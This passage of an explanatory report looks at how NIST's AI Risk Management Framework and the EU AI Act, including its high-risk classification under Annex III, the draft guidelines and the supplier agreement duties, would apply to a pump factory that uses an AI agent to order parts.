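NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, from the US standards agency, is broader and voluntary. It divides the work into four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. For the pump factory, these might mean naming who answers for the agent, listing what its orders affect, running the tests, and keeping the reserve and fallback ready. The framework doesn't specify how many closures to simulate or set a maximum loss. NIST is revising version 1.0, and in April 2026 it published a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure. It also has an initiative on AI agent standards that covers testing, evaluation and assurance, according to Pillsbury's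 *NIST AI Agent Standards*.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act imposes its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs a third-party assessment, or if its use is listed in Annex III of the Act. The text of *Annex III* on artificialintelligenceact.eu does not list ordering goods, so an agent that only orders pump kits is almost certainly not high-risk.

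Two entries could still matter to some firms. One covers safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* explains that, under the draft guidelines, a system falls within this entry only if it directly protects the infrastructure from physical harm and its operator is an officially designated critical entity. The draft excludes systems that only optimise cost or efficiency.

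One of the European Commission's examples, a system that forecasts imbalances in an electricity grid, is close to an ordering agent. Bad forecasts could mislead market players and even disrupt supply, but the system does not count as high-risk because the link to harm is indirect. For the same reason, an agent that orders spare parts for a waterworks would probably not count as high-risk, even though a missing part could eventually matter a great deal.

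The other entry covers employment, including systems that allocate tasks based on individual behaviour. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) gives the example of assigning shifts to the workers with the best punctuality records. If the pump factory let its agent schedule warehouse staff this way, that could make the system high-risk.

The guidelines could still change, because the Commission had not adopted a final version by 20 November 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Under the draft, human involvement in decisions would not by itself keep a listed system out of the high-risk class. The high-risk duties for Annex III systems apply from 2 December 2027.

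Some duties apply to ordinary systems too. Firms must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. People must also know when they are dealing with an AI system, which could matter if a language-model agent writes to a supplier's staff. Neither duty requires firms to test how a system handles a disruption. Even for high-risk systems, technical guidance is incomplete. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists one published harmonised standard, on quality management, with the rest still in development.

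For high-risk systems, the amended Act also requires written agreements with the suppliers of AI models, tools and components. A firm whose ordering agent is not high-risk has to negotiate its own terms. The most useful term for the pump factory would be advance notice of every new version, because the case covers only version 12.
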